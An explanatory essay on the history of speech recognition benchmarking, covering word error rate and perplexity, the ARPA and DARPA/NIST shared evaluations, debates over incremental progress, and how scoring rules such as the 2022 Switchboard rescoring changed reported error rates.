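# What speech recognition benchmarking teaches about measuring AI progress

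## How speech recognition is tested

In automatic speech recognition, a computer converts spoken words into text. Dictation software, video captions and voice assistants depend on it. Researchers have tested it on shared recordings with a common score since the 1980s, longer than almost any other AI ability, and the score has stayed in use through several generations of the technology. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) compares more than 60 systems on 11 sets of recordings by their word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard*, the live version of that ranking, still ordered systems by their average word error rate in April 2026. This long record is useful to anyone who designs evaluations or judges claims of progress, because problems with the tests have had time to develop.

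### From sound to words

A speech recogniser converts a sound wave into a string of words. The computer stores the wave as a list of measurements, 16,000 a second for a typical microphone recording and 8,000 for a telephone line. Most systems first reduce these to the frequencies present every hundredth of a second. Converting the frequencies into words requires information about what words sound like and which words tend to follow which. Older systems kept the information about word order in a separate component, the language model, which estimates how likely each word is given the words before it. Many newer systems learn it together with the sounds.

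Some speech is much harder to transcribe than other speech. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the standard textbook, lists four things that vary: the size of the vocabulary, whom the speaker is addressing, the microphone and background noise, and the speaker's accent or age. People speak more slowly and clearly when they read aloud or talk to a machine, so that speech is easier to transcribe than conversation. An error rate is nearly meaningless without the name of the test, because rates differ so much between tests. In the textbook's summary of strong results from about 2023 and 2024, the share of words wrong on English tests ranges from 1.4% for clearly recorded audiobooks to 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones, and the share on a Swahili test reaches 51.2%.

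Testers score a speech recognition system by comparing its output with a reference transcript, the human-made transcript that counts as the correct answer. Read speech takes little work to transcribe because the prompt already supplies the text, except where the reader slips. For spontaneous speech, a transcriber has to listen through every false start and mumble. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) describes the usual precautions. The transcribers are highly motivated (often they are the experimenters themselves), they hear the recording before anyone adds artificial noise to it, and a committee often settles the more difficult passages.

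Lippmann put the errors left in reference transcripts at under 0.009% for read digits, under 0.4% for read newspaper sentences and under 4% for spontaneous telephone conversations. He inferred these limits from listeners' error rates in ordinary listening tests, assuming that transcribers make fewer mistakes. An error rate of up to 4% in the transcripts hardly matters while machines get 30% of the words in a conversation wrong, but it matters a good deal once they approach 5%. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) brought error rates down partly by correcting the reference transcripts.

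### Word error rate

A scoring program lines up the system's output with the reference transcript and counts three kinds of mistake. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a word the system missed, and an insertion is a word nobody said. With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the reference transcript,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

usually given as a percentage. Lower is better.

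Suppose the speaker said "the ferry leaves the harbour at noon" and the system wrote "the fairy leaves harbour at about noon". "Fairy" for "ferry" is a substitution, the missing second "the" is a deletion, and "about" is an insertion. That makes three errors for seven spoken words, an error rate of 42.9%. Comparing the two sentences position by position would give four mismatches. The program instead looks for the alignment with the fewest errors.

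The rate can exceed 100%, because N counts only the words in the reference, while a system can insert any number of extra words. If the speaker said "recognise speech" and the system wrote "wreck a nice beach", the best alignment has two substitutions and two insertions against a two-word reference, which gives a rate of 200%. A system that output nothing would score exactly 100%, all deletions, so bad output can score worse than none. Rates above 100% are rare over a whole test, but a few errors can give a single utterance a high rate. In an example Jurafsky and Martin take from a real family phone call, the system made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion on a 13-word remark, a rate of 76.9%.

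The usual way to score a whole test set, which *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) writes out as a formula, is to divide the total number of errors by the total number of reference words. This keeps a very short utterance from having a large effect on the result, as it can when the rates of separate sentences are averaged. The ferry sentence and the "wreck a nice beach" sentence together contain seven errors in nine reference words, a rate of 77.8%, but the average of their two rates is 121.4%.

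Older papers often report accuracy instead, and readers have to check how it was calculated. The handbook of EAGLES, a European project on standards for language technology, warns in its entry *Recognition score* that the fraction of words correctly recognised leaves out insertions, so it can flatter a system that adds words nobody said. Word error rate also has a weakness, because it counts every word equally and missing "Tuesday" is no worse than missing "of". Jurafsky and Martin say that researchers generally agree a weighted measure would be better, but have never managed to agree on one that works for every application.

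### The recordings and the institutions behind them

Much of the history of speech recognition testing involves three American organisations. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, at times called ARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, funded many of the research programmes and sponsored the tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, administered the tests and published the scoring software. The Linguistic Data Consortium, at the University of Pennsylvania, distributes the recordings and transcripts. DARPA gave all its research groups the same objectives, data and evaluation methods. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues recall that the consortium began in 1992 because a shortage of shareable data was holding the field back.

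Six collections of speech come up again and again.

**Resource Management** consists of sentences read aloud, of the kind a naval officer might put to a database about ships, and has a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It was used in five DARPA tests between 1987 and 1989, according to *Resource Management RM1 2.0* (Price, Fisher and colleagues, 1993). The sentences were largely artificial. The designers turned sample queries into patterns with slots for items such as ship names, then filled the slots to get about 2,850 sentences, as described in *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989), a report to DARPA from the contractor Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN).

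The **Wall Street Journal** corpus replaced the naval one in the early 1990s. It consists mostly of people reading sentences from the newspaper. According to Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development*, the change was needed because the naval language was artificial and limited, and systems had improved enough to make this obvious. The newspaper offered rich language and 50 million words of text from which to build language models. The planners also wanted spontaneous speech, but transcribing it cost too much, so they chose read speech for most of the training data and aimed to use the spontaneous speech mainly in the tests.

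**Broadcast News** is the transcription of actual news programmes, including interviews in the street. NIST ran tests on it from 1996 to 1999.

**Switchboard** is a collection of telephone calls from the early 1990s in which strangers discuss a set topic. It holds 2,430 conversations averaging six minutes, about three million words in all.

**CallHome** is a set of 120 telephone calls of up to 30 minutes each, in which callers talked about whatever they liked, mostly with relatives or close friends. NIST's 2000 telephone test used 20 Switchboard-style conversations and 20 from CallHome, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Transcripts* (2002). Researchers usually report results on the two halves side by side. The CallHome half is harder, and *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) gives two reasons: people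 talk more casually to family than to strangers, and almost all the training data for telephone speech resembles Switchboard.

**LibriSpeech** contains over 1,000 hours of audiobooks read by volunteers. It has an easier part, "clean", and a harder one, "other". An existing recogniser transcribed all the speakers, and those with fewer errors went into "clean". The easier part is therefore speech that a machine already handled well.

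### Why the data come in three parts

By the time of the Wall Street Journal collection, DARPA was dividing each collection into three sets. Developers built the system from the training set and used the development set to try out ideas and adjust settings. The test set, which DARPA called the evaluation test, was for the formal measurement. This measurement needs fresh recordings because a system can do well on its training recordings by memorising their peculiarities, and developers who try fifty variants on one set will tend to pick one that happens to suit it.

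BBN's work in 1987 shows the usual procedure. The company had 600 training sentences from each speaker, and it built its models from 570 of them and kept the other 30 for its own checks. In August the National Bureau of Standards sent 25 test sentences per speaker for the formal test. By the following year, researchers were tuning their systems on the October 1987 test and measuring them on a new test set from May 1988.

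An improvement on one test sometimes failed to appear on the next. Schwartz and colleagues tried a new technique for smoothing their statistical models. With one of the standard grammars, it cut the word error rate on the May 1988 test from 3.4% to 2.7%, but on the February 1989 test, with the same grammar, the error rate rose from 2.9% to 3.1%. The 0.2-point increase may well be chance, and the technique helped on both tests when no grammar was used. Still, anyone who had seen only the May 1988 result with the grammar would have expected too much of the technique.

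A three-way split is limited because all three parts normally come from the same collection, with the same kind of speaker, topic and microphone. Lippmann observed that recognisers developed for one collection generally did worse on others, because their makers had tuned vocabulary, grammar and sound processing to the conditions they expected in the test.

### Perplexity

Vocabulary size is a poor measure of how hard a recognition task is, because context rules out most words most of the time. Perplexity measures how much choice remains. It is roughly the number of equally likely next words that the language model has to choose between.

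In a string of random digits, each of the ten digits is as likely as any other at every point, and the perplexity is 10. For ordinary text the words are not equally likely, so the calculation takes an average. The EAGLES handbook, in its entry *Formal definition*, sets it out. Take a passage of N words, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the language model gave to each word that actually came next. Then

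perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For the digits, every p is 1/10, so the perplexity is 10 for a string of any length. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. If the model gives a probability of zero to any word that occurs, the perplexity is infinite.

BBN showed that perplexity matters by running one system on the Resource Management task with the same 1,000-word vocabulary but three different grammars, or rules about which words may follow which. With the sentence patterns that had generated the test material, perplexity was 10 and the system got 97.8% of words right. A looser grammar, which allowed any pair of neighbouring words found in those patterns, had a perplexity of 60 and gave 89.9%. With no grammar, any word could follow any other, and accuracy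 fell to 65%. The EAGLES handbook says that constraints on a 1,000-word task can be strong enough to make it easier than recognising digits, and that this was true of all the early systems of the HARPY type, which dates from the 1970s.

Comparisons across collections are messier. *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a summary from around 2000, gives these figures:

| Material | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Word error rate |
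|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (with both "zero" and "oh") | 11 | 11 | about 0% |
| Resource Management | 1,000 | 60 | 4% |
| Spoken air-travel queries | 1,800 | 12 | 4% |
| Wall Street Journal | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15% |
| Broadcast News | over 80,000 | 200–250 | 20% |
| Conversational speech | over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30% |

The air-travel task has nearly twice the vocabulary of Resource Management but the same error rate, which makes sense given its much lower perplexity. Conversation, in the last row, breaks this pattern, with a lower perplexity than newspaper text but twice the error rate. Perplexity is calculated from text, so it doesn't account for slurred speech, bad telephone lines or words that sound alike.

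Perplexity also depends on the language model as much as on the text, and on whether the model has seen the text before. One of BBN's statistical models had a perplexity of about 20 on its own training data and about 60 on independent data, which again shows why separate test sets are needed. The word-pair grammar also had a nominal perplexity of 60, but its error rate on independent test data was 22%, compared with 10% for the statistical model, in part because it forbade several word pairs that appeared in the test.

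### What a lower error rate can mean

BBN also ran its 1987 system, with the word-pair grammar, on two speakers of its own. Accuracy was 98.2%, against 89.9% for the four speakers whom Texas Instruments had recorded for the official data, so errors were about four-fifths lower with the same recogniser and grammar. Schwartz and colleagues presumed that this was at least partly because the BBN speakers had talked more carefully, and they judged the benefit to be at least as large as the gains from better algorithms. An easier grammar or a corrected transcript can have a similar effect. Whether a falling error rate counts as progress therefore depends on the conditions of the test.

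## Setting a target and running a shared evaluation

In October 1969 John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a letter in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". He thought researchers in the field had become good at attracting money without learning much. In passages quoted in Kube-Dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history of the period, he compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote that most of its researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Pierce wrote that the typical researcher became convinced he could solve the whole problem, then spent a lot of time and money without gaining any simple, clear, sure knowledge. Sponsors had reason to take notice of Pierce because three years earlier he had chaired the committee whose report ended American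 government funding of machine translation for more than a decade.

He also argued that people can follow a conversation because they have a general sense of what it is about and can guess what they fail to hear. He concluded that a machine that typed out ordinary speech would need something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He put the state of the art at about 95% recognition, for small vocabularies and few speakers, and saw no economic use for it.

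Researchers at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory drafted a reply the following month. It was angry in places, and they accused Pierce of having already killed speech work at Bell Laboratories and of writing mainly for the people who fund research. They conceded that typing out speech often requires understanding it, but pointed out that a computer taking spoken commands can rule out those that make no sense at that moment, and that most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type. A computer of the day could recognise 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy. They called this not good enough, but expected useful results in narrow tasks once machines were ten times faster.

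Their most important concession was that experimental results in the field were, regrettably, often obscure, as Pierce had complained. They explained that computer science was a young experimental subject with no settled standards for a good experiment. Their only remedy was to urge people to plan experiments from which they would learn more than whether a method had worked, and they did not suggest a common test.

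### A target for 1976

Larry Roberts, who directed ARPA's computing office, wanted a computer that could understand speech. In March 1970 his office called a meeting at Carnegie Mellon University to find out whether one was feasible. According to Nilsson (2010), a history of AI by a researcher of that generation, Roberts wanted a system that would work over the telephone, have a 10,000-word vocabulary and be ready in 1973. The meeting set up a study group under Allen Newell, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist. Its members included Dennis Klatt, who later wrote the standard review of the programme. The group concluded in its May 1971 report that three years was too short for what Roberts wanted, but that five years gave a reasonable chance of reaching a smaller target.

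| | Roberts's first idea | Final specification | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Sound | telephone | good microphone, quiet room | close-talking microphone, computer terminal room |
| Speakers | many, cooperative | many, cooperative, General American dialect | three men and two women |
| Tuning to each speaker | not stated | slight | 20 to 30 sentences |
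| Language | not stated | highly artificial syntax, narrow task | artificial grammar, questions about AI papers |
| Semantic error | under 10% | under 10% | 5% |
| Date | 1973 | 1976 | August 1976 |

The group cut the vocabulary to a tenth, dropped the use of the telephone and extended the deadline by three years. In return, ARPA got a target that an outsider could check on a given date. The specification called for a demonstration in 1976, with "a moderate chance of success".

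Unlike word error rate, semantic error counts whole sentences, and a sentence is wrong only if the system's interpretation would make the computer do the wrong thing. A misheard "the" usually doesn't count as an error. In a test of 23 sentences at the end of 1976, Hearsay-II, a second system built at Carnegie Mellon, got at least one word wrong in 19% of the sentences, but its semantic error was 9%. The measure suited a machine that answers questions, but it means that Harpy's 5% can't be compared directly with a word error rate from the 1980s.

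Newell's group also asked for public data. Kube-Dojo quotes the report as saying that claims about speech systems would be impossible to understand unless researchers tested the systems on publicly available data of known structure. The group cared less about assigning credit than about learning why systems succeeded and failed. It also wanted measurements inside each system, so researchers could trace an error to the stage that caused it.

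ARPA launched the programme in October 1971 with about $3 million a year for five years. Five organisations had contracts to build systems, and others did supporting research on the sounds of speech.

### Harpy and the dispute over its goals

Harpy answered spoken questions about a collection of summaries of AI papers, such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?". Its designer, the doctoral student Bruce Lowerre, combined the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and the way neighbouring words run together into a single network of 15,000 points. Every sentence the grammar allowed was a path through this network. The program worked through the recording from left to right, matched each short piece of sound against the network, and dropped any path that scored much worse than the best one so far. It typically had to examine only about 3% of the network at each step.

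Harpy needed much less computation than the target allowed. The specification let processing take a few times as long as the speech itself on an imagined machine that performed 100 million instructions a second, or between 200 and 500 million instructions for each second of speech. Harpy took 80 seconds to process one second of speech, but its machine performed only 0.35 million instructions a second, so it needed about 28 million. Carnegie Mellon still estimated the cost at about five dollars a sentence.

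Four systems reached a final test in 1976. The branching factor in this table is the average number of words the grammar allows next, a rougher measure related to perplexity.

| System | Task | Test utterances | Speakers | Branching factor | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | document retrieval | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | document retrieval | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% |
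| HWIM (BBN) | travel planning | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | data retrieval | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% |

Harpy met the specification and the other systems missed it, except perhaps Hearsay-II with its easier grammar. How much this shows is disputed, because the specification fixed the size of the vocabulary but not how many of the 1,000 words could come next at any point. Each contractor therefore in effect chose how hard its own test would be. BBN's system had about six times as many words to choose from at each point as Harpy. The EAGLES handbook makes the harshest version of this complaint, remarking that systems of the Harpy type had an easier job than recognising digits.

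Other terms were vague too. The specification required many speakers but didn't define whether five was enough. Later accounts disagree about whether 20 to 30 training sentences per speaker counted as slight or extensive tuning. BBN's result also depends on what counts as an error. Nilsson reports that HWIM responded correctly to 41% of the sentences and nearly correctly to another 23%. Its designers said that the test did not reflect the system's potential and that they could have done better with more time. But BBN had already used 31 of the 64 different test sentences while building the system, which if anything helped its score.

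Correcting the scores for branching factor is unreliable. SDC's system had a much lower branching factor than BBN's but a higher error rate. Hearsay-II's developers ran it on 34 utterances with several grammars and found that one grammar allowed fewer next words on average than another but had nearly twice the semantic error rate, 20.6% against 11.8%. They suspected that the grammar with the higher average concentrated its choices in a few places and was easy everywhere else. However, the two results differ by only three sentences, seven errors against four.

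The samples in the main test were just as small. Hearsay-II's 9% error rate represents two wrong sentences, and a third error would have put it over the 10% limit. Kube-Dojo in fact gives 16% for the easier grammar. Harpy's 5% is much more reliable because it comes from 184 utterances.

Kube-Dojo judges that the programme's plan for comparing systems worked, because ARPA could see which design met a published target. That seems right for Harpy and Hearsay-II, which Carnegie Mellon tested on the same task with the same data. The claim is hard to accept for the other two systems, which had different tasks, speakers and recording conditions. Hearsay-II's developers called comparisons between the programme's systems extremely difficult. The study group had asked for shared data in 1971, but five years later the contractors still had no shared test.

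### Charles Wayne and the common task

ARPA did not continue the work immediately after 1976. According to Church (2017) in *Emerging trends*, American funding for speech and language research resumed only in the mid-1980s, through Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA. Church blames the gap on Pierce's criticisms, but they can hardly be the whole explanation, since ARPA began its $15 million programme two years after Pierce's letter. The disputed ending of that programme probably contributed too.

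Wayne's new idea was to organise the research around evaluation, so that a sponsor could see at regular intervals what the money had bought. Church calls this proof against glamour and deceit, and thinks that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the arrangement the common task. DARPA and NIST settled into roughly this procedure:

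1. The sponsor and the researchers agree on the task, and the organiser publishes a detailed definition and an evaluation plan before the project starts.
2. NIST writes the scoring software and publishes it at the start as well.
3. Every group receives the same training data and development data.
4. When a test falls due, NIST sends out a sealed test set, that is, recordings that the developers have not seen, without the reference transcripts.
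5. Each group runs its system on its own computers and returns the output by a deadline.
6. NIST scores all the outputs with the same program.
7. The groups meet at a workshop, see one another's results and explain how their systems work.

If the scoring program is released first, groups can't argue afterwards about what should have counted as an error, and they can run it themselves on the development data. The workshop comes last because a table of scores shows only who did best. Groups had to reveal their methods when they presented their results, so a technique that worked at one laboratory could appear in the others' systems by the next test.

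The Resource Management tests, which used the naval database queries, were the first long run of this procedure. David Pallett, who led the work at NIST, reported in 1989 that his team had developed a uniform scoring procedure and a program to apply it, and had supplied test material in March 1987, October 1987, June 1988 and February 1989. A fifth test followed later that year. BBN, Carnegie Mellon, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and SRI took part in the early tests, and NIST expected AT&T Bell Laboratories and a second MIT group to join them for the February 1989 test.

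Unlike in 1976, all these groups worked with the same 1,000 words, recordings and standard grammars, so nobody could do well by picking an easier grammar without everyone noticing. New test recordings arrived every seven or eight months, so BBN found that a smoothing technique that had helped on one test set slightly hurt results on the next. The groups also tuned their systems on the old test sets. This did little harm while new ones kept coming, but tuning on test data became a serious problem for later researchers who reused the same test for many years.

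### The organiser's choices

A shared evaluation needs a funder, and recordings are a large part of the expense. DARPA funded the contractors, while NIST, according to Pallett's *NIST-DARPA Interagency Agreement* (1992), coordinated the design and distribution of the data, ran the tests and analysed the results. NIST staff checked the air-travel and newspaper recordings and sent them out on compact discs that MIT produced, and they planned to collect a limited amount of speech themselves. The cost of recordings limited what DARPA could test. By 1992 it had a task in which people put spontaneous questions to an air-travel information system, but Doddington reports that collecting enough of this speech for training cost too much, which was the main reason for starting the Wall Street Journal collection.

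Test data are a small fraction of the total, so it is practical to make them more realistic than the training data. The trial test of February 1992 had about 1,200 utterances for systems meant to work with any speaker. About 200 of these were spontaneous dictation, and another 200 were the same sentences read aloud later from a transcript. Since the words are identical, any difference in error rate between the two sets comes from the way people spoke. Evaluators in other fields could copy this design, which takes little work.

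Participation widened over time. The first Resource Management tests involved four groups, all close to the DARPA programme. By the early 1990s, the committee that planned the newspaper tests, chaired by George Doddington, had members from IBM, AT&T, Texas Instruments and the start-up Dragon, as well as from the universities and NIST. Most of the 12 members worked for organisations that built speech recognition systems, so they were helping to design tests that their own organisations would take. They knew better than anyone which tests were feasible and informative, but they also had an interest in which ones were chosen. DARPA's programme manager and NIST balanced that interest, since neither had a system of its own.

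The committee met ten times in its first few months, mostly by teleconference, and its members disagreed about training data. Some wanted no limit, on the ground that finding more data is a legitimate way to improve a system. Others wanted every group to train on one fixed set, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a better result came from the method or from more data. Doddington writes that the committee could not reach consensus and could only recommend several alternative sets of conditions. The groups then lacked the computing power to process all the test material. A sponsor should allow any data to find out how good the technology has become, but fix the training data to find out which method works better. A single ranking can't show both, and an organiser who offers many conditions risks having few entries in each.

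The members compromised on other matters, such as whether readers should say punctuation aloud. One faction wanted them to say "comma" and "period" because people usually do so when dictating. Another thought scripted punctuation would be unnatural and would fill the collection with two or three very common words. The committee had half of the sentences recorded each way.

Evaluators also have to decide when to move to a harder task. Resource Management lasted about five years, until better systems had exposed the limits of its artificial language. Doddington also faulted it for not measuring whether a system understood anything. A test stops being useful once researchers no longer believe that further gains on it would carry over to the speech they care about, which can happen before the error rate reaches zero.

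DARPA made the change gradually. It began with a pilot collection because many of the design decisions were untried, and NIST held a "dry run", a full rehearsal of the test, in February 1992. NIST also planned to run the naval, air-travel and newspaper tests side by side that year. Such an overlap takes extra work, but without it, results from before and after a change of task can't be compared. If the same system has a 4% error rate on the old test and 15% on the new one, the difference shows how much harder the new test is.

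### What Liberman and Church credit to the method

Liberman's first point, as Church relays it, is that automatic scoring with public software allowed hill climbing. A researcher changes one thing, runs the test on development data, keeps the change if the error rate falls, and then tries another. Contractors had at first objected to being tested twice a year, but they began testing themselves every hour once they had the software.

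The shared tests also created a community. Groups that used the same data and the same measure could learn from one another's results, and this became valuable enough that many joined without DARPA funding. The programme benefited from these groups' ideas without paying for their research.

The method also changed the kind of research people did. Speech is ambiguous, so a system has to choose the most likely interpretation in thousands of uncertain cases. Statistical methods are good at this and improve with more data, which made the shared collections more valuable. Liberman thinks this feedback helped machine learning flourish. In his experience, error rates under this method fall by a roughly constant percentage each year until they level off. Most of the decline comes from many small improvements, and he considers a 1% gain worth celebrating.

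Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, add that the emphasis on evaluation was good for neural networks. Colleagues had suggested to them that researchers were slow to accept these networks because nobody could check whether they were a good idea. With a shared benchmark, a lower error rate is enough for an unfashionable group to be taken seriously. The suggestion comes from private conversations, and Church and Liberman also credit faster computers and larger data sets, so it is hard to say how much the benchmarks themselves contributed.

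All of this is testimony from people inside the field, two of whom helped to build it. There is no comparison group, because nobody ran a second speech programme without shared tests in the same years. The closest is the ARPA programme of the 1970s, which had a shared target but no shared test. It ended in an argument about whose task had been harder.

### Small steps and the top of the tree

The standard complaint is that shared tests reward small, safe improvements to whatever already works. Levinson (1995), in *Speech Recognition Technology*, made this complaint at length after a National Academy of Sciences colloquium on voice communication with machines. He had opened the discussion by asking how the best laboratory systems compared with people. Many participants answered that the systems' error rate was only about ten times too high, and that systems much like the existing ones would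 eventually match people. Levinson was in a small minority that disagreed with both claims.

Levinson's main argument was an analogy with astronomy. Ptolemy's followers put the earth at the centre and predicted the positions of the planets by adding more and more circles. With enough circles, their predictions were better than those of the first crude sun-centred models. The wrong theory would therefore have won a competition scored on planetary positions. Newton's account of forces only later made the right theory both simpler and more accurate. Levinson thought that transcribing words was like predicting positions. He argued that meaning is the essence of speech, and that a machine that could extract the meaning of a sentence would get the words too. He objected to systems that used meaning only to improve a transcript because they reversed this order.

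Levinson also borrowed a warning from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus about the "first-step fallacy". Someone who wants to reach the moon can climb a tree and truthfully report steady progress until they reach the top. He doubted that the tests measured the right thing. Some participants had said that people did little better than machines on the air-travel task. Levinson didn't believe this, and thought it would prove little even if true, because researchers had ended up fitting the task to what their systems could already do and it only vaguely resembled ordinary talk.

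The ARPA programme offers some evidence on his side. Dragon, a Carnegie Mellon system built in the early 1970s by the doctoral student James Baker, treated speech as a chain of hidden states, each with a probability of leading to the next, and looked for the most probable sequence of words. It was not in the final test in 1976. Harpy, which won, used Dragon's network without the probabilities between states. Yet Nilsson says that most recognisers, as of 2010, used elaborations of Dragon's statistical techniques, and Hearsay-II's developers expected Harpy's network to be hard to extend to richer kinds of knowledge. The test correctly identified the best system for its target, but that system was a poor guide to the methods the field would later adopt.

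But the later shared tests did not exclude probabilistic methods. Hidden Markov models, the family Dragon belonged to, dominated the field by the time Levinson complained about them, and Liberman's argument about betting explains why a large test with a common score would favour them. Neural networks then displaced much of that technology in the same way. Church and Liberman credit them with most of the recent progress on almost all the language benchmarks that researchers track. So the majority at the colloquium was probably wrong to expect the eventual systems to resemble those of the 1990s. Levinson was right that the field needed a large change of method, but he seems to have been wrong about which one, since the new systems still learn to transcribe and researchers still rank them by word error rate.

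Researchers also had a reason for taking small steps. Church and Liberman recall that in the 1990s researchers had been struggling with problems that were too hard, and deliberately turned to simpler ones that they could solve with the data then becoming available. Church and Liberman no longer think this is enough. Repeating a phrase from an earlier essay by Church, they write that research papers are turning into "a giant leaderboard", where publication depends on the numbers and hardly at all on insight. They describe much of the work at today's very large conferences as incremental, "perhaps too incremental", and say that a small change to a fashionable method is still the easiest way for a young researcher to establish credentials. They also warn that benchmark scores tend to overstate performance with real users.

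A sponsor can do something about this, because it chooses the next test and decides how much to spend on work outside it. Levinson wanted the field to acknowledge openly that the incremental route might stop short of the goal, and to put some effort into basic research on how machines could understand a message. He did not ask DARPA to abolish the tests. Church and Liberman give funding agencies similar advice, arguing that looking ten years or more ahead is part of their job. They note that managers of industrial laboratories find this advice much harder to follow because they have to show practical results sooner.

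## Scoring the output

NIST scored every group's output with one program, sclite. But someone must first decide which differences between two transcripts count as errors. For example, the reference transcript may have "I'm" where a system wrote "I am", or the system may have left out an "um" that the speaker said. On the Switchboard test, where the best systems now have error rates below 5%, changing the rules for such cases can cut an error rate in half.

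### Aligning the transcripts

The scoring program finds the word substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn the reference into the system's output with the lowest total penalty. It fills in a grid with the reference words down the side and the output words along the top. Each cell holds the lowest penalty for turning the reference up to that row into the output up to that column. The program calculates each cell from three neighbours it has already filled. A diagonal step pairs two words and adds no penalty if they match, a step down deletes a reference word, and a step to the right inserts an output word. The last cell holds the total penalty, and tracing the lowest-penalty steps back from it gives the alignment.

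The sclite manual from NIST gives insertions and deletions a weight of 3 and substitutions a weight of 4. These weights favour alignments that keep matching words together, which sometimes raises the error count. Suppose the speaker said "one two three four five" and the system wrote "four five six seven eight". With equal weights, the best alignment is five substitutions. With NIST's weights, five substitutions total 20, while matching "four five" and counting three deletions and three insertions totals 18, so the program reports six errors instead of five. Such cases are rare, but because of them two correct scoring programs can report slightly different error counts for the same transcripts.

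### Deciding what counts as the same word

Before the alignment comes normalisation: rules applied to both transcripts so that differences of spelling or format do not count as errors. NIST kept many of its rules in a mapping file, a list of replacements. In the March 2000 telephone test, according to the notes that NIST (2000) released with the results, the file merged variant spellings of words such as "uh-huh" and turned all hesitation sounds into a single symbol. The *Fall 2004 Rich Transcription (RT-04F) Evaluation Plan* (2004), which NIST wrote for a later DARPA programme, sets out the whole procedure:

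1. An annotator writes out each contraction in the reference in its most likely full form, so "he's" becomes either "he is" or "he has".
2. The scorer removes coughs, laughter and background noises from both transcripts.
3. The mapping file merges variant spellings, splits compound words and expands each contraction in the output into all its possible full forms.
4. Hyphens become spaces.
5. The program aligns the transcripts, leaving out passages where two people on the same channel talk at once.
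6. It adds up the errors and divides by the number of words in the reference.

The plan counted spelling mistakes as errors, including writing "their" for "there." NIST took the correct form of a word from a dictionary or, if the dictionary had no entry, searched the internet for the most common form.

NIST's rules were more lenient about hesitations and broken-off words, which were optional. A system could leave out an "um" without penalty, but the "um" still counted as a reference word, so a system that skipped every hesitation got a larger denominator with no added errors. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, describe deleting every hesitation from the output of their recogniser at Microsoft, because a hesitation could only add errors. Even so, the recogniser's most common substitution on the Switchboard test was to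 write "uh-huh" or something similar for a hesitation. It did this 29 times, adding about 0.14 points to its word error rate that it would have avoided by leaving those places blank.

Expanding contractions before scoring can raise or lower the error rate. Suppose the reference is "I'm going home on Friday" and the system outputs "and going home on Friday". That is one substitution in five words, an error rate of 20%. If the scorer first expands "I'm" to "I am", the reference has six words and the same output contains a substitution and a deletion, so the rate rises to 33.3%. But if the system got "I'm" right and wrote "Monday" for "Friday", the expansion lowers the rate from 20% to 16.7%, because the correct contraction now counts as two correct words.

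Faria and colleagues recommend listing both forms in the mapping file as alternatives, so that the program counts one word or two as appropriate. NIST's software already allowed this. It also allowed alternatives in the reference for a particular spot in the recording, such as "what are" or "what're" where nobody can tell which the speaker said. For a mumbled "the", one alternative can be no word at all.

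### The 2022 rescoring of the Switchboard test

Faria and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by scoring the same outputs under different rules. The outputs came from several commercial services and an IBM research system. They commissioned a professional linguist to check the references against the recordings. The linguist could consult the original transcripts and four sets of transcripts from paid human services, but none of the machine output. The table gives word error rates in per cent, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

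| Scoring rules | IBM research | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references and mapping file | 4.63 | 8.25 | 8.62 | 11.10 |
| Mapping file from 2003 | 4.40 | 8.07 | 7.96 | 10.88 |
| Mapping file from 2004 | 4.39 | 8.05 | 7.95 | 10.86 |
| Corrected references | 2.72 | 5.65 | 6.08 | 8.65 |
| Contractions accepted in either form | 2.63 | 5.51 | 5.79 | 8.41 |
| Hesitations removed from output | 2.45 | 5.28 | 5.30 | 8.41 |
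| "Uh-huh" and the like optional | 2.43 | 5.17 | 4.54 | 7.55 |
| "Uh-huh" and the like removed from output | 2.37 | 5.08 | 4.54 | 7.55 |
| Each speaker's side scored as one long segment | 2.30 | 5.01 | 4.50 | 6.42 |

IBM's error rate fell by half with no change to its output. The corrected references account for 1.67 points of the 2.33-point drop. The vast majority of the changes to the references concerned contractions rather than misheard words. A script supplied with the test had expanded every contraction in the references, whatever the speaker actually said. Faria and colleagues reversed this, and the linguist then listened to each case to decide between forms such as "I'm" and "I am". They don't say how much of the 1.67 points came from contractions and how much from real transcription errors.

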